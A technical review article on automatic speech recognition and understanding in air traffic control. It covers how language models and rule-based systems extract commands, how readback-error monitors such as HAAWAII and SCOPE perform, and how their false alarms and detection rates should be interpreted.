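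The rules got 11.5% of London pilots' commands wrong and failed to extract about 8.6%. With perfect transcripts, these shares fell to 3.1% and 5.4%, so recognition errors caused nearly three-quarters of the wrong commands but only a little over a third of the missing ones. Since an unflagged wrong entry is usually worse than a missing one, better recognition improves safety more than the overall extraction rate suggests.

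Missing flight data also hurt the Icelandic results. The team had no flight plans for that airspace, and 10% of the callsigns used were absent from the surveillance data. The rules identified the callsign in 88.4% of pilots' transmissions in Icelandic airspace, compared with 95.9% in London.

### Weighting errors by their consequences

An extraction rate gives equal weight to a wrong runway and a wrong greeting. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026) weights errors by the harm they could do. It tests 11 general-purpose language models on 1,000 transmissions from ground control at Singapore's Changi Airport.

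Five tower controllers from Beijing rated how serious it would be to miss or misunderstand each kind of detail. Callsigns received a weight of 1.00, runways and conditions 0.95, taxiways 0.90, other vehicles 0.65, frequencies 0.30 and greetings 0.05. The score for a transmission is

score = *r* × (weights of the critical details that are correct) / (weights of all critical details).

The factor *r* is 1 if the model identifies the type of action. If it does not, *r* is 0 for a high-risk action such as taxiing or holding, 0.4 for a medium-risk one such as pushing back from the gate, and 0.8 for a low-risk one.

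Suppose a controller tells one aircraft to give way to another, and the model gets the first aircraft's callsign right but misidentifies the second. The model's output scores 1.00/1.65 = 0.61, although software acting on that record would predict that the first aircraft will give way to the wrong traffic. A strict version of the score avoids this by giving zero for any error in the action or a critical detail.

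On clean text, Gemini 3 Flash had the best risk score, 0.69. GPT-5.1 scored 0.68 and had the best strict score, 0.42, meaning it got everything critical right in 42% of transmissions. The strongest models usually got callsigns right. Runways were much harder. Several models identified fewer than one in five, although the test mentions a runway only 68 times, too few for a precise figure.

When the team gave GPT-4o-mini transcripts from Whisper's large version instead of clean text, its risk score fell from 0.45 to 0.07 and its strict score from 0.16 to zero. It still identified types of action almost as well as before, so most of the loss was in the details. Formatting may explain some of the fall. A detail counts as correct only if at least about 90% of it matches the reference text, and Whisper often writes numbers as digits. If the reference spells them out and the team did not convert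 them, a correct number would count as an error. Chang and colleagues give no word error rate for these transcripts and did not try the stronger models on speech.

The models in the Singapore test had no training for the task and saw one transmission at a time, without a list of callsigns or the preceding conversation, which is a severe handicap. Ahrenhold, Helmke and colleagues (2023), in *Validating Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding for Pre-Filling Radar Labels*, found that removing the callsign list cut the share of correctly recognised commands from 92.1% to 66.9% in a Vienna simulation. Newer models have also replaced those tested in Singapore. The Singapore scores are good evidence against connecting a general-purpose model to the radio without preparation, but they do not show how well a current model would do with tuning and traffic data.

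### Words that fit more than one meaning

Some transmissions are ambiguous even when every word is clear, so better speech recognition cannot resolve them. Older studies cited by Helmke and colleagues link about 20% of communication errors to similar callsigns on the same frequency, and 10% to confusion between speeds and headings.

Shortened callsigns make the first problem worse. Helmke and Ohneiser (2024), in *Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding in Air Traffic Management*, note that people may shorten BAW486 to "speed bird six", which could also mean BAW386 if that flight is on the same frequency. The software should compare a shortened callsign with every flight that could be listening, including any whose track has disappeared. If more than one fits, it should ask which was meant. It can also warn the controller when flights with similar callsigns, such as Norwind 412 and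 Norwind 472, are due in the same sector, so the controller can have one of them temporarily use a different callsign.

Private aircraft have even more names. *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (Sangeetha, Chiu and colleagues, 2025) notes that "N123AB", "Cessna 23AB" and "Skyhawk" can all refer to one aircraft. The paper's software, written for airports without a tower, gives the language model a list of nearby aircraft with the make, model, distance and direction of each. This helps the model identify which aircraft "Skyhawk" refers to, unless two Skyhawks are nearby.

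When a controller runs numbers together, the software has to work out where one ends and the next begins. An example in Helmke and Ohneiser begins "lufthansa three twenty one one seventy knots". It means Lufthansa 321 at 170 knots, but the words also fit Lufthansa 320 at 1,170 knots. No airliner flies that fast, so a simple limit on speed rules out the second reading. Without that limit, the software may record the wrong speed for the wrong flight if Lufthansa 320 is also on the frequency.

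A number without a unit may be a level, a heading or a speed. "Two four zero" could be any of the three, but "three eight zero" cannot be a heading because headings stop at 360. The conversation can help the software tell which is meant. If the controller has just cleared Norwind 412 to flight level 240, a reply of "two four zero" probably means the level. But the software must not use the clearance to fill in a number that the pilot did not say, because a wrong readback would then look correct.

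### The correct readback at Haneda

Two people can hear the same words correctly and still disagree about what the words permit. On 2 January 2024, a Japan Airlines A350 landed on a runway at Tokyo's Haneda Airport and hit a Coast Guard aircraft waiting there to take off. All 379 people on the airliner escaped, but five of the six on the Coast Guard aircraft died.

The controller had told the Coast Guard crew that they were "number one", meaning first in the queue for departure, and cleared them to taxi to holding point C5, short of the runway. The crew read back the holding point and "number one" correctly, but believed they had permission to enter the runway, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board's interim report of December 2024. The controller did not notice the aircraft on the runway, and the airliner's crew did not see it in time. The board examined all three failures, so the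 misunderstanding alone does not explain the collision.

Command extraction could have worked perfectly here and still missed the problem, because the software had no way to detect what the crew believed. Both transmissions would have produced the same record, a clearance to taxi to C5, so a comparison would have found no error. A high confidence score would also have been justified, because the software would have been right about the words and their standard meaning.

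Software that issues clearances can reduce this risk by leaving out information that a pilot could mistake for permission, and by stating the limit explicitly, as in "hold short of runway three four right". The pilot then has to read back the restriction. The readback doesn't prove that the crew understood it, so the software also has to check whether the aircraft stops.

### Accepting, asking or referring

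When an interpretation is uncertain, the software can accept it, ask the speaker to repeat it, or refer it to a controller. If the software is unsure what a controller said, it should ask on the controller's screen, because the pilot may have misheard the same clearance. If it is unsure what a pilot said and a controller is handling the flight, it should also ask there and let the controller decide whether to call the pilot. Only software that handles the radio itself would ask the pilot directly.

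The software also needs a way to mark a radio call as unclear. Otherwise it has to choose a plan even when the pilot has not stated one. Sangeetha and colleagues let their language model choose "insufficient information" when a call does not reveal where an aircraft is going, and "other intent" when the call is clear but fits none of the expected plans.

The choice between accepting and asking depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the interpretation is right, *C*ₐ the cost of accepting a wrong one and *C*ᵩ the cost of a needless question. Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*ₐ. Asking has an expected cost of *pC*ᵩ, assuming that the answer settles the matter and that a question is needless only when the interpretation was already right. The software should accept if

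*p* > *C*ₐ / (*C*ₐ + *C*ᵩ).

Suppose accepting a wrong level does 200 times as much harm as asking a needless question. The confidence threshold for accepting is then 200/201, or 99.5%. At 97% confidence, accepting would do 0.03 × 200 = 6 units of harm on average and asking would do 0.97, so the software should ask. A wrong radio frequency might do only 10 units of harm, because the pilot will get no answer and call back. The threshold then falls to 10/11, or 91%, and the software should accept a frequency at the same 97% confidence.

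These penalties are illustrative. A real system would take them from the hazard assessment, and the penalty for asking a question would change with the traffic. If a channel carries five ten-second exchanges a minute, ten seconds remain free. A ten-second question after every sixth exchange would use more than eight of them on average. On a channel that busy, a question can delay a clearance that another aircraft needs urgently.

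The wording of the question also matters, because "confirm level two four zero" invites a busy pilot to say yes, while "say again level" makes the pilot supply the number and takes less time than asking for the whole message. If the second answer is still doubtful, the software should refer it to a controller, because the same accent or noise may make a third attempt fail too.

### Checking the confidence score

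The threshold works only if the software's confidence is calibrated, meaning that interpretations scored at 90% are right about 90% of the time. Developers check this by grouping test results by score and counting the errors in each group. Suppose 40 of 1,000 levels scored at 99.8% turn out to be wrong. Their true accuracy is 96%, so the average loss from accepting one is 8 units, not 0.4, and the software should have asked about all of them.

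A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores *z* by a number *T* before turning them into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = e^(*z*ₖ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

Developers choose *T* using recordings held out from training. If two candidates differ by 4 in raw score, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 98.2% with *T* = 1 and 88.1% with *T* = 2. Changing *T* does not reorder the candidates, so it corrects overconfidence but not a wrong first choice.

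Developers need a lot of evidence to justify a high threshold. To be 95% sure that the error rate above a threshold is no more than 0.5%, they need about 600 independent test cases with no errors. For 0.01%, they need about 30,000. They also have to check noisy channels, pilots and each type of command separately, because scores can look well calibrated on average over all speech but be far too high for pilots on noisy channels.

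### Keeping several candidate meanings

The software can keep more than one possible meaning for a transmission. If it cannot tell whether Norwind 412's pilot read back 240 or 220, it can keep both, and a conflict alert can check each level. Here, only 220 would take the aircraft through the flight at 230, so someone needs to ask the pilot to confirm the level. If both levels were clear of traffic, the question could wait a few seconds for a quieter moment, but the software would still have to resolve it before clearing another flight into either level.

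Conformal prediction is a method for deciding how many candidates to keep. Developers take *n* past transmissions whose meaning they know and, for each, calculate

*s* = 1 − (probability that the software gave to the correct meaning).

A high *s* means that the software gave the correct meaning a low probability. To include the correct meaning at least 99% of the time, the method sorts these values from lowest to highest and takes the one at position 0.99(*n* + 1), rounded up. With 999 transmissions, that is the 990th. If its value is 0.93, the software keeps every candidate meaning of a new transmission that has a probability of at least 0.07.

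If the software gives level 240 a probability of 70%, level 210 22% and every other level less than 7%, it keeps two candidates and asks. If it gives level 240 a probability of 96%, it keeps only that one. The method does not need calibrated probabilities, because it sets the cut-off from how the software performed on known cases.

However, the 99% is an average over all transmissions. Suppose 90% of transmissions are clear and the software always keeps their correct meaning, but it keeps the correct meaning of only nine in ten noisy ones. The total is still 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 99%, even though the software discards the correct meaning of one noisy transmission in ten. Developers can set separate cut-offs for noisy speech, pilots and each type of command if they have enough examples of each.

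The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the joint probability of the past transmissions and the new one does not depend on their order. A new sector, an unfamiliar accent, a failing radio or an emergency can break this assumption, as can GNSS interference that removes callsigns from the surveillance list. The guarantee is therefore weakest on corrupted input, when it matters most. An operator can compare the candidates with the clearances that are later confirmed and raise an alarm if the correct meaning is missing too often, but this check takes time to detect a sudden change.

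The method also cannot recover a meaning that was never a candidate. The Icelandic surveillance data lacked one callsign in ten, so if the list were built only from that data, no cut-off could include the right flight 99% of the time. The software would need to add "a flight not on the list" as a candidate, and to ask a question or refer the message whenever it kept that candidate.

### The errors that controllers left standing

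Referring a doubtful entry to a controller helps only if the controller looks at it and corrects it. The Vienna simulation described earlier, in which 219 commands remained wrong or missing with speech recognition, provides some evidence on this.

Ahrenhold and colleagues later adjusted the count for the way Vienna's controllers work. For example, they no longer expected a heading in the label when the controller had cleared the flight for its final approach in the same transmission. The adjusted count was 198 errors (3.1%) with speech recognition, slightly fewer than before, and 445 (7.0%) with the mouse alone. Speech recognition now left just under half as many errors as the mouse, compared with a third as many before the adjustment. The software had initially missed or got wrong about 480 commands, so the controllers left roughly two in five of its errors uncorrected.

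The table gives missing and wrong entries together as a share of the commands spoken.

| Type of entry | Mouse only | Speech recognition with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| Speed | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Heading | 12.0% | 2.6% |
| Waypoint | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| Arrival route | 33.6% | 8.0% |
| Rate of climb or descent | 23.8% | 9.4% |
| Approach clearance or change of frequency | 1.8% | 3.6% |

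The large improvement for arrival routes means little, because controllers at Vienna do not normally enter them. Waypoints did not improve, and approach clearances and frequency changes got worse. Ahrenhold and colleagues explain that these last entries appeared on a fourth line of the label, which controllers could see only by moving the mouse over it.

The 198 errors also include 68 extra values that did not match any command to that flight, about as many as the 65 with the mouse alone. Speech recognition mainly prevented omissions. An extra value can be harder to notice than a blank. The display accepts values automatically after ten seconds, which is convenient for those recognized with high confidence, but a doubtful value can be accepted just because the controller was too busy to look. Ahrenhold and colleagues suggest using eye tracking to check whether the controller has looked at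 an entry and, if not, drawing attention to it with a sound or a visual cue.

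## Catching wrong readbacks and aircraft that depart from their clearance

Once software can turn speech into structured records, it can compare a clearance with its readback and warn the controller if they differ. It can also compare the clearance with what the aircraft does next. Controllers already make both comparisons, so the software is useful only if it catches errors they miss without giving them too many false alerts.

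### How many wrong readbacks controllers catch

FAA studies from the 1990s found that pilots made errors in at most 1% of readbacks, or about one an hour on each frequency, according to *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (2017). The paper is by Chen, Kopald and colleagues at MITRE, a research organisation that advises the FAA.

Helmke and colleagues report that controllers catch 90% of these errors en route, 63% in towers and 50% in approach control. They credit the en-route and tower figures to two FAA reports by Cardosi, *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (1993) and *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (1994). The approach figure comes from a 1993 journal article by Morrow, Lee and Rodvold.

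Other summaries of the same research don't quite agree. Chen and colleagues write that tower controllers left 40% of wrong readbacks uncorrected, which is close to Helmke's figure. But they call Cardosi's en-route and approach results "similar", which is hard to reconcile with 90% and 50%. They also cite a later study in which 6% of readbacks were wrong and controllers missed 92% of the errors, and suggest that different methods may explain the gap. They describe this later study as one of approach control, but the report they cite has "En Route" in its title. A safety case should therefore take these figures and their definitions from the original reports.

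The samples are also small and old. The tower study used 49 hours of tape, which would contain about 50 errors at one error an hour. That small sample alone gives the 63% a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points either way. Readback habits have also changed. In US approach control, Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix found that full readbacks rose from 60% in 1996 to more than 82% in 2004.

### Where the 80% claim comes from

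Papers on readback monitors often open with the claim that miscommunication is involved in about 80% of aviation incidents. Researchers have worded this claim more strongly over time. Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues (2021), in *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition to Increase ATM Safety*, wrote that miscommunication was involved "at least as a circumstance" in incidents reported to a NASA database. A year later, Helmke and colleagues called it the cause of roughly 80% of incidents and accidents, citing a 2004 Airbus briefing note. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute the 80% to "readback anomalies" in the abstract of *SCOPE*, though they still refer to miscommunication in general in the introduction.

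The NASA database cannot support the stronger versions of this claim. Its reports are not a representative sample of incidents, because pilots, controllers and others submit them voluntarily, as *Pilot and Controller Communications* (1994) explains. Readback and hearback errors were also only one of three types of communication error in an FAA analysis of the same database. The 2021 paper gives a much lower figure, based on EUROCONTROL data in which miscommunication caused roughly 30% of incidents. The share of wrong readbacks that controllers miss is a better argument for a monitor.

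### HAAWAII's monitor

HAAWAII's monitor uses a state machine to follow the conversation with each flight separately. Each flight is in one of a fixed set of states, and a transmission or a long silence can move it to another.

| State | What puts a flight in it |
|---|---|
| Unknown | The monitor has heard nothing relevant yet |
| Expecting a readback | The controller gives a command that the pilot must repeat |
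| Readback correct | The pilot repeats every command correctly |
| Readback wrong | The pilot repeats a command with a different value or direction |
| Readback missing | The pilot leaves out a command, or does not answer within a set time, such as 30 seconds |
| Corrected | The controller corrects or repeats the command |
| Hearback error | The controller does not respond to the wrong or missing readback, or corrects only part of it |

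Further states cover pilots' reports and requests.

Suppose the controller clears Norwind 412 to flight level 240 and the pilot reads back 220. The flight's status changes from "expecting a readback" to "readback wrong". If the controller repeats 240, it changes to "corrected". If the controller starts talking to another flight instead, it changes to "hearback error". In the 2021 design, a yellow light appears as soon as the readback looks wrong, and turns red if the controller does not correct it within a few seconds.

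The 2021 paper shows how a pilot's expectations can lead to a wrong readback. A Lufthansa pilot asks for flight level 380, the controller clears the flight to 370, and the pilot reads back 380. In another example, a pilot asks to fly direct to waypoint AKI, the controller clears the flight to AKC, and the pilot reads back AKI. The controller replies "roger alfa kilo india". The monitor keeps its warning because the controller may have agreed by accident, and should have said "recleared" to change the clearance.

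The comparison has to allow for how pilots talk. In recordings from three air navigation providers, pilots left out units such as "flight level" in 26% to 42% of transmissions, so the monitor accepts a missing unit. It also accepts "speed" in place of "reduce", but not "right" in place of "left".

Missing callsigns are harder to deal with. In the older research that Helmke and colleagues cite, about a quarter of all readbacks and 42% of wrong ones had an incomplete or missing callsign. Timing can help, since Chen and colleagues found that a reply straight after an instruction came from the right pilot more than 99% of the time. But software that relies on timing will miss a pilot who answers a call meant for someone else. Pilots did this in 0.2% to 0.8% of cases in the older research, and the people involved noticed only 39% of these mistakes.

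The 2021 design also has a questionable rule for pilots who do not answer. The monitor first shows a missing readback. If the controller repeats the clearance and the pilot still does not answer, the monitor cancels the warning and keeps the previous clearance. That may suit a controller who knows the flight is out of contact, but software that issues clearances should refer the flight to a person.

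### The test on Icelandic recordings

Helmke and colleagues tested the monitor on 7.7 hours of speech from Iceland's en-route airspace, recorded in the summer of 2020 with the silences removed. The 6,720 transmissions formed about 2,200 exchanges, 87 of which contained a readback error. About half of the errors were missing readbacks.

The team tested the rules on recognised speech, on perfect transcripts, and on perfect annotations, in which people had also extracted the commands. They also trained a neural network to classify pairs of transmissions. In the combined version, the network could confirm or reject the readbacks that the rules had flagged as wrong.

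| Input and method | Errors caught, of 87 | False alarms | Detection rate | False alarm share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect annotations, rules | 84 | 19 | 97% | 18% |
| Perfect transcripts, rules | 82 | 113 | 94% | 58% |
| Recognised speech, rules | 72 | 163 | 83% | 69% |
| Recognised speech, neural network | 37 | 133 | 43% | 78% |
| Recognised speech, combined | 71 | 145 | 82% | 67% |

The combined monitor raised 216 alerts, of which 145 (67%) were false. Most of the false alarms came from interpreting the words. With the rules alone, replacing perfect annotations with automatic command extraction added 94 false alarms, while replacing perfect transcripts with recognised speech added 50.

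In one exchange, the controller told a flight to continue climbing and to cross waypoint RAPAX at 08:38 or later. The pilot read back both instructions correctly. The software missed the time restriction in the controller's message and attached RAPAX to the climb in the pilot's readback, so its records of the two messages differed.

The team also reports an accuracy of 93%. This figure looks much better than the 67% false alarm share because 96% of the exchanges contained no readback error. A monitor that never raised an alert would have been 96% accurate.

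The 82% detection rate may be somewhat too high. An automatic search picked out possible readback errors and people then checked them, so the 87 errors exclude any that the search missed.

Controllers left 19 of the 87 errors (about 22%) uncorrected. A monitor could help most with these, but the team does not say how many of them its monitor caught. Even if it caught them all, fewer than one in eleven of its alerts would have been for an uncorrected error. Helmke and colleagues point out that they counted errors according to the rule book, and that the count does not mean Iceland has a safety problem.

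The neural network's results show how misleading tests on constructed errors can be. The team made 129,000 artificial examples by changing values in real transmissions, and trained the network on 80% of them. It caught 98.1% of the errors in the remaining examples, but only 43% of those in the real recordings. Part of the drop is because the team had not trained it to detect missing readbacks, but that does not explain its 133 false alarms.

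### Why most alerts are false

Even a much better monitor could raise mostly false alerts, because wrong readbacks are rare. Suppose 2% of readbacks are wrong, and a monitor catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of correct ones. Of 1,000 readbacks, 20 are wrong and 980 are correct. The monitor raises 18 true alerts (20 × 0.9) and 49 false ones (980 × 0.05), so 73% of its alerts are false.

In general,

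false alarm share = (1 − *e*)*F* / [*eD* + (1 − *e*)*F*],

where *e* is the share of readbacks that are wrong, *D* is the detection rate and *F* is the share of correct readbacks that the monitor flags.

HAAWAII's laboratory trial shows how much depends on *e*. Six Icelandic controllers played both controller and pilot in 76 exchanges, 51 of which contained a deliberate error. The monitor caught 42 of the errors and raised six false alarms, a detection rate of 82% and a false alarm share of 13%. The paper's abstract gives 80% and 11%, but the counts match the figures in the body.

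False alarms made up 13% of the monitor's alerts, compared with 67% on live recordings, but the share was low because two-thirds of the exchanges contained errors. The monitor flagged six of only 25 correct readbacks, or 24%, compared with about 7% of the error-free exchanges in live traffic. If it performed the same way when only 2% of exchanges contained errors, about 93% of its alerts would be false.

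HAAWAII's original goal was to catch at least half of all errors with a false alarm share below 10%. In the example with 18 true alerts, that allows only two false ones, so the monitor could flag no more than about 0.2% of correct readbacks. Helmke and colleagues calculated a similar limit in 2021, finding that the software could meet the goal only if it misinterpreted the controller or the pilot in fewer than 0.2% of command pairs. The lowest rate they knew of from outside the laboratory was 0.6% for controllers alone. Adding an assumed 2% for pilots, they predicted a false alarm share of 62%, close to the 67% they later measured.

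Their calculation also suggests that software can reduce false alarms by declining to interpret some command pairs. Software that interprets only half of the pairs correctly, gets 0.1% wrong and declines the rest would have a false alarm share of 8.9%, compared with 20% for software that gets 98% right and 0.5% wrong. But declining leaves many readbacks unchecked. The display should show which ones, or a controller may take the lack of an alert as confirmation.

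### SCOPE: a language model on written transcripts

SCOPE, published in May 2026, uses a general-purpose language model to sort readbacks into five classes: correct, incorrect, incomplete, non-standard and unknown. The last class covers exchanges that are not readbacks, such as a controller asking a pilot to report a heading.

A small classifier first suggests a class for each exchange, or labels it unknown if it lies too far from every readback example in the training data. The software then looks up past exchanges with similar instructions, up to four for each class, and gives them to the language model along with the classifier's suggestion. The model works out the purpose and details of each message before choosing the final class. It also explains its choice, and the software drafts a corrected readback.

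Deng and colleagues tested SCOPE on 1,140 exchanges from Chinese air traffic control. It classified 91.05% correctly, compared with 87.02% for the small classifier alone. The language model helped most with incorrect readbacks, raising the share classified correctly from 72% to 91%. Incorrect readbacks often differ from the clearance by a single digit, and the small classifier tended to treat them as correct.

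The test was easier than live monitoring in several ways. Controllers had transcribed the speech, so SCOPE's input contained no speech recognition errors. The researchers made the incorrect, incomplete and non-standard readbacks by altering correct ones, a shortcut similar to the one that inflated the results of HAAWAII's neural network. Only 48% of the exchanges were correct readbacks, compared with about 98% in live traffic. If SCOPE misclassified 9% of correct readbacks as errors, roughly in line with its overall error rate, it would raise about 88 false alerts and 18 true ones per 1,000 live readbacks.

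Deng and colleagues also report that SCOPE corrected 96.63% of faulty readbacks. It corrects a readback by repeating the controller's instruction with the callsign moved to the end, which is easy once it has found an error. The results cover 284 incorrect readbacks, but the test set contains only 268, so the count may be based on what SCOPE labelled incorrect, which would leave out the errors it missed.

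The check also has to be fast. A smaller version took 3.17 seconds per exchange, with an accuracy of 88.07%. Deng and colleagues compare this with the 4.7 seconds that pilots take on average to respond, according to an ICAO model, but the 3.17 seconds do not include speech recognition. If recognition took another two seconds, the alert would come after the average pilot had started to act.

### Which errors deserve an alert

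Most uncorrected readback errors do no harm. Chen and colleagues estimated that US towers have one runway incursion, in which an aircraft enters a runway without permission, for every 163,000 hearback errors, which are wrong readbacks that the controller misses. They assumed one wrong readback an hour on each of two frequencies at about 500 towers, and attributed 129 incursions over six years to hearback errors. They also treated every tower as open around the clock, so the true risk per error is probably higher, though still tiny. Nearly all the alerts from a monitor that treated every error alike would therefore be for harmless ones.

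Chen and colleagues also studied 150 conversations between pilots and ground controllers at New York's Kennedy airport to learn which differences in readbacks controllers accept. Controllers insisted on a correct readback in only three. In one of those, the pilot was cleared to cross runway 31L but twice read back 13L, which is a different runway. The table combines their findings with the distinctions that Helmke and colleagues draw, and the last column gives a suggested response.

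| Difference | How controllers treat it | Response from a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Different order or missing unit | Accept it | None |
| Missing callsign | Usually accept it | None, unless a similar callsign is on the frequency |
| Missing left or right in a taxi instruction | Accept it if the route is clear | None |
| Slightly different speed | May accept it | Quiet mark on the display |
| Wrong radio frequency | Corrected it at Kennedy; a pilot who uses it will usually call back | Quiet mark on the display |
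| Wrong level, turn direction or runway | Correct it | Immediate alert |
| "Hold short" missing or incomplete | Should always require a full readback | Immediate alert |

These rules can matter as much as the speech recognition. Chen and colleagues tested a rule that raises an alert if the pilot's readback leaves out either "hold short" or the runway, using 220 instructions to hold short of a runway at Kennedy. Under this rule, 21 readbacks should have triggered an alert. The software caught 19 of them but also flagged 18 of the 199 complete readbacks, so 49% of its alerts were false. Even perfect software would have raised an alert for about one instruction in ten, which the team considered too many. Accepting readbacks that included either "hold short" or the runway would have removed 12 of the 21 alerts, but controllers might not consider that safe.

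A short delay would also avoid unnecessary alerts. In five of the nine cases where the pilot mentioned neither "hold short" nor the runway, the controller corrected the omission unprompted. Ten retired controllers at MITRE liked the idea of the system waiting to see whether the controller would act before it sounded an alert. They rejected the idea of it suggesting a correction for the controller to read out, because they felt this took away too much discretion. Controllers could object to SCOPE's drafted readbacks for the same reason.

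Waiting is risky, however, because an aircraft descending at 2,000 feet a minute loses more than 300 feet in ten seconds. A monitor can wait longer if the aircraft is still far above its cleared level than if it is about to reach it.

### The level selected in the cockpit

A pilot may read back a clearance correctly, but the crew may still set a different level. Pilots usually enter a new level on the autopilot's control panel, and many transponders send this selected altitude to the ground when a suitable secondary radar interrogates them. Some ADS-B messages also include it. The software can compare the selected altitude with the cleared level in the flight data.

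Suppose the controller clears Norwind 412 to descend from flight level 340 to 240, and the pilot reads back 240 but sets 220. The readback monitor can't detect the error because the readback was correct. A radar that rotates once every 12 seconds can pick up the wrong setting within one rotation of the pilot entering it. At 2,000 feet a minute, the aircraft needs five minutes to reach 240, so the controller has plenty of time to correct the mistake. The controller would have much less time if the clearance were to descend only 1,000 feet.

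The selected level also helps to judge a doubtful readback. A pilot cleared to flight level 240 who reads back 220 but selects 240 probably misspoke, whereas one who selects 220 as well probably misheard and will fly to the wrong level unless someone intervenes.

This check also produces false alarms. The crew needs a few seconds to enter a new level, so the software should wait before comparing it with the clearance. On a procedure with several height limits, the crew may set the final level and let the flight computer keep to the limits on the way. On final approach, crews often set the altitude they would climb to if they abandoned the landing. At lower levels, the selected altitude also depends on the pressure setting, and some aircraft do not transmit the selected altitude at all. A safety case needs detection and false alarm rates measured on the local traffic, and published figures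 seem scarce.

### The track flown

A track conformance check compares the aircraft's movement with its clearance. It can detect errors that neither the readback nor the selected level shows, such as when a crew sets the right level but flies through it. It can only detect them once the aircraft has begun to deviate.

Small deviations are normal, so the software needs a tolerance. If the tolerance is *δ*, the aircraft moves away from its cleared level at rate *v* and reports arrive every *T* seconds, the longest delay before one report exceeds the tolerance is

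*δ*/*v* + *T*.

With a tolerance of 300 feet, a descent of 2,000 feet a minute and a radar that updates every 12 seconds, detection can take up to 21 seconds: 9 for the aircraft to exceed the tolerance and 12 for the next radar report. By then, Norwind 412 could be 700 feet below flight level 240 and only 300 feet above traffic at 230. Waiting for a second report to confirm the deviation would take another 12 seconds, and the aircraft would have passed through 230 by then. A smaller tolerance would give an earlier warning but more false alarms.

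A turn in the wrong direction takes the aircraft sideways off its cleared path, and one or two radar reports may be enough to reveal it. However, the pilot may have turned deliberately to avoid weather or another aircraft, and false position data can also look like a deviation.

There is less time to catch a mistake on the ground. The hold-short line is often about 90 metres from the centre of the runway, which is 60 metres from the edge of a wide one. An aircraft taxiing at 15 knots covers those 60 metres in about eight seconds. At Haneda, the crew read back their clearance correctly and then entered the runway, so software could not have detected the misunderstanding until the aircraft crossed the line.

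The table shows what each check can reveal about a cleared level.

| What happens | Readback | Selected level | Track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot mishears, reads back and sets the wrong level | Error appears within seconds | Error appears at the next reply after the crew sets it | Error appears after the aircraft passes the cleared level |
| Pilot misspeaks but sets the right level | Harmless error appears | No error | No error |
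| Pilot reads back correctly but sets the wrong level | No error | Error appears at the next reply after the crew sets it | Error appears after the aircraft passes the cleared level |
| Crew sets the right level but flies through it | No error | No error | Error appears after the deviation starts |
| Another flight accepts the clearance | Error appears if the software recognises the callsign | Other flight's setting changes without a clearance | Other flight leaves its level |
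| Controller gives the wrong level, and the pilot reads it back and flies it | No error | No error | No error |

In the last case, the pilot reads back and follows the clearance correctly, but the clearance is wrong. A conflict alert may catch the error if the new level brings the aircraft close to another. Software can warn earlier by checking the cleared level against other flights as soon as the controller says it. Neither will help if the wrong level is free of traffic, for example when the controller meant to keep it clear for a later arrival.

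### Combining speech with selected levels and tracks

Combining these checks could remove many false alarms. Suppose the 1,000 readbacks in the earlier example all concern levels. The readback monitor raises 18 true alerts and 49 false ones. Suppose also that 12 of the 18 pilots who made an error misheard and set the wrong level, while the other six only misspoke. If the software alerts the controller only when the selected level is also wrong, it keeps the alerts for the 12 serious errors and drops those for the six harmless ones. If 2% of flights with correct readbacks show a different selected level for other reasons, about one of the 49 false alerts remains. The share of alerts that are false then falls from 73% to about 8%.

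That calculation assumes that the software has recorded the clearance correctly. If the controller says 240 and the software records 210, a correct readback and a correct selected level will both differ from the record, which is a common-cause failure. In HAAWAII's London recordings, the software misinterpreted 3.6% of controllers' commands and 11.5% of pilots', so perhaps a quarter of the false alerts would come from misinterpreting the controller. About 12 of the 49 false alerts would then remain after the second check, plus one for other reasons. With 12 true alerts, 52% of all alerts would be false.

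The software needs separate evidence of what the controller said, such as a level the controller entered by hand or confirmed on the display. Agreement between the readback and the selected level is not enough, because the two would also agree if the pilot had misheard.

Measured results for combined monitors are limited. *AIRHILT* combines speech recognition, cameras and ADS-B to warn of conflicts on a simulated runway. In one scenario, the controller clears a flight to land on runway 01, the pilot reads back 19, and the controller replies "roger". The controller then clears another aircraft to take off from runway 01. The software issues a caution if a readback is wrong and there is activity on the runway. It issues a more urgent warning if the runway is occupied and an aircraft is due within eight seconds or is on approach.

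The developers ran each of their runway scenarios ten times, with varying visibility and radio noise. On average, the first spoken warning came 7.66 seconds after the conflict began. Speech recognition took 5.88 seconds per transmission and processing a camera image took about 0.4 seconds, though the developers had not tried to optimise the speed. The cameras typically did not detect an aircraft until it was 125 metres away, a distance an airliner landing at 140 knots covers in less than two seconds. The developers give no detection rate or false alarm share, and they do not compare the system with a version that uses only speech or only tracks, so the benefit of combining the two remains unmeasured.

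AIRHILT's design also shows how a missing feed can weaken a combined monitor. When none of its fixed rules applies, it calculates a score:

*S* = 0.50*V* + 0.35*A* + 0.15*C*.

*V*, *A* and *C* measure the evidence from cameras, speech and the general situation on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0.75 triggers a caution, and 0.50 triggers a milder advisory. If the cameras fail and *V* falls to zero, the score cannot exceed 0.50, and if speech is lost, it cannot exceed 0.65. Losing either feed rules out a caution by this route. The software should instead treat a lost feed as unknown and recalculate the score from the feeds that still work, because a zero implies that working cameras showed a clear runway.

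## Choosing safe actions when the traffic picture may be wrong

The checks described so far leave some positions in doubt and miss some errors. Software that issues clearances, or suggests them to a controller, still has to choose a speed, heading or level for each aircraft. Much recent research on this problem concerns small drones, which rely on GNSS both for their own positions and for the positions their neighbours broadcast.

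### Why a small position error can mislead a trained policy

A policy is a rule that turns the observed traffic into an action. In reinforcement learning, software develops its policy by trial and error in a simulator, which rewards good outcomes and penalises bad ones. The drone policies described below are penalised when another aircraft comes too close and for every change of speed, so they learn to hold their speed until a conflict requires a change. This is efficient when positions are accurate, but the training does not reward keeping a spare margin for errors that did not occur in training.

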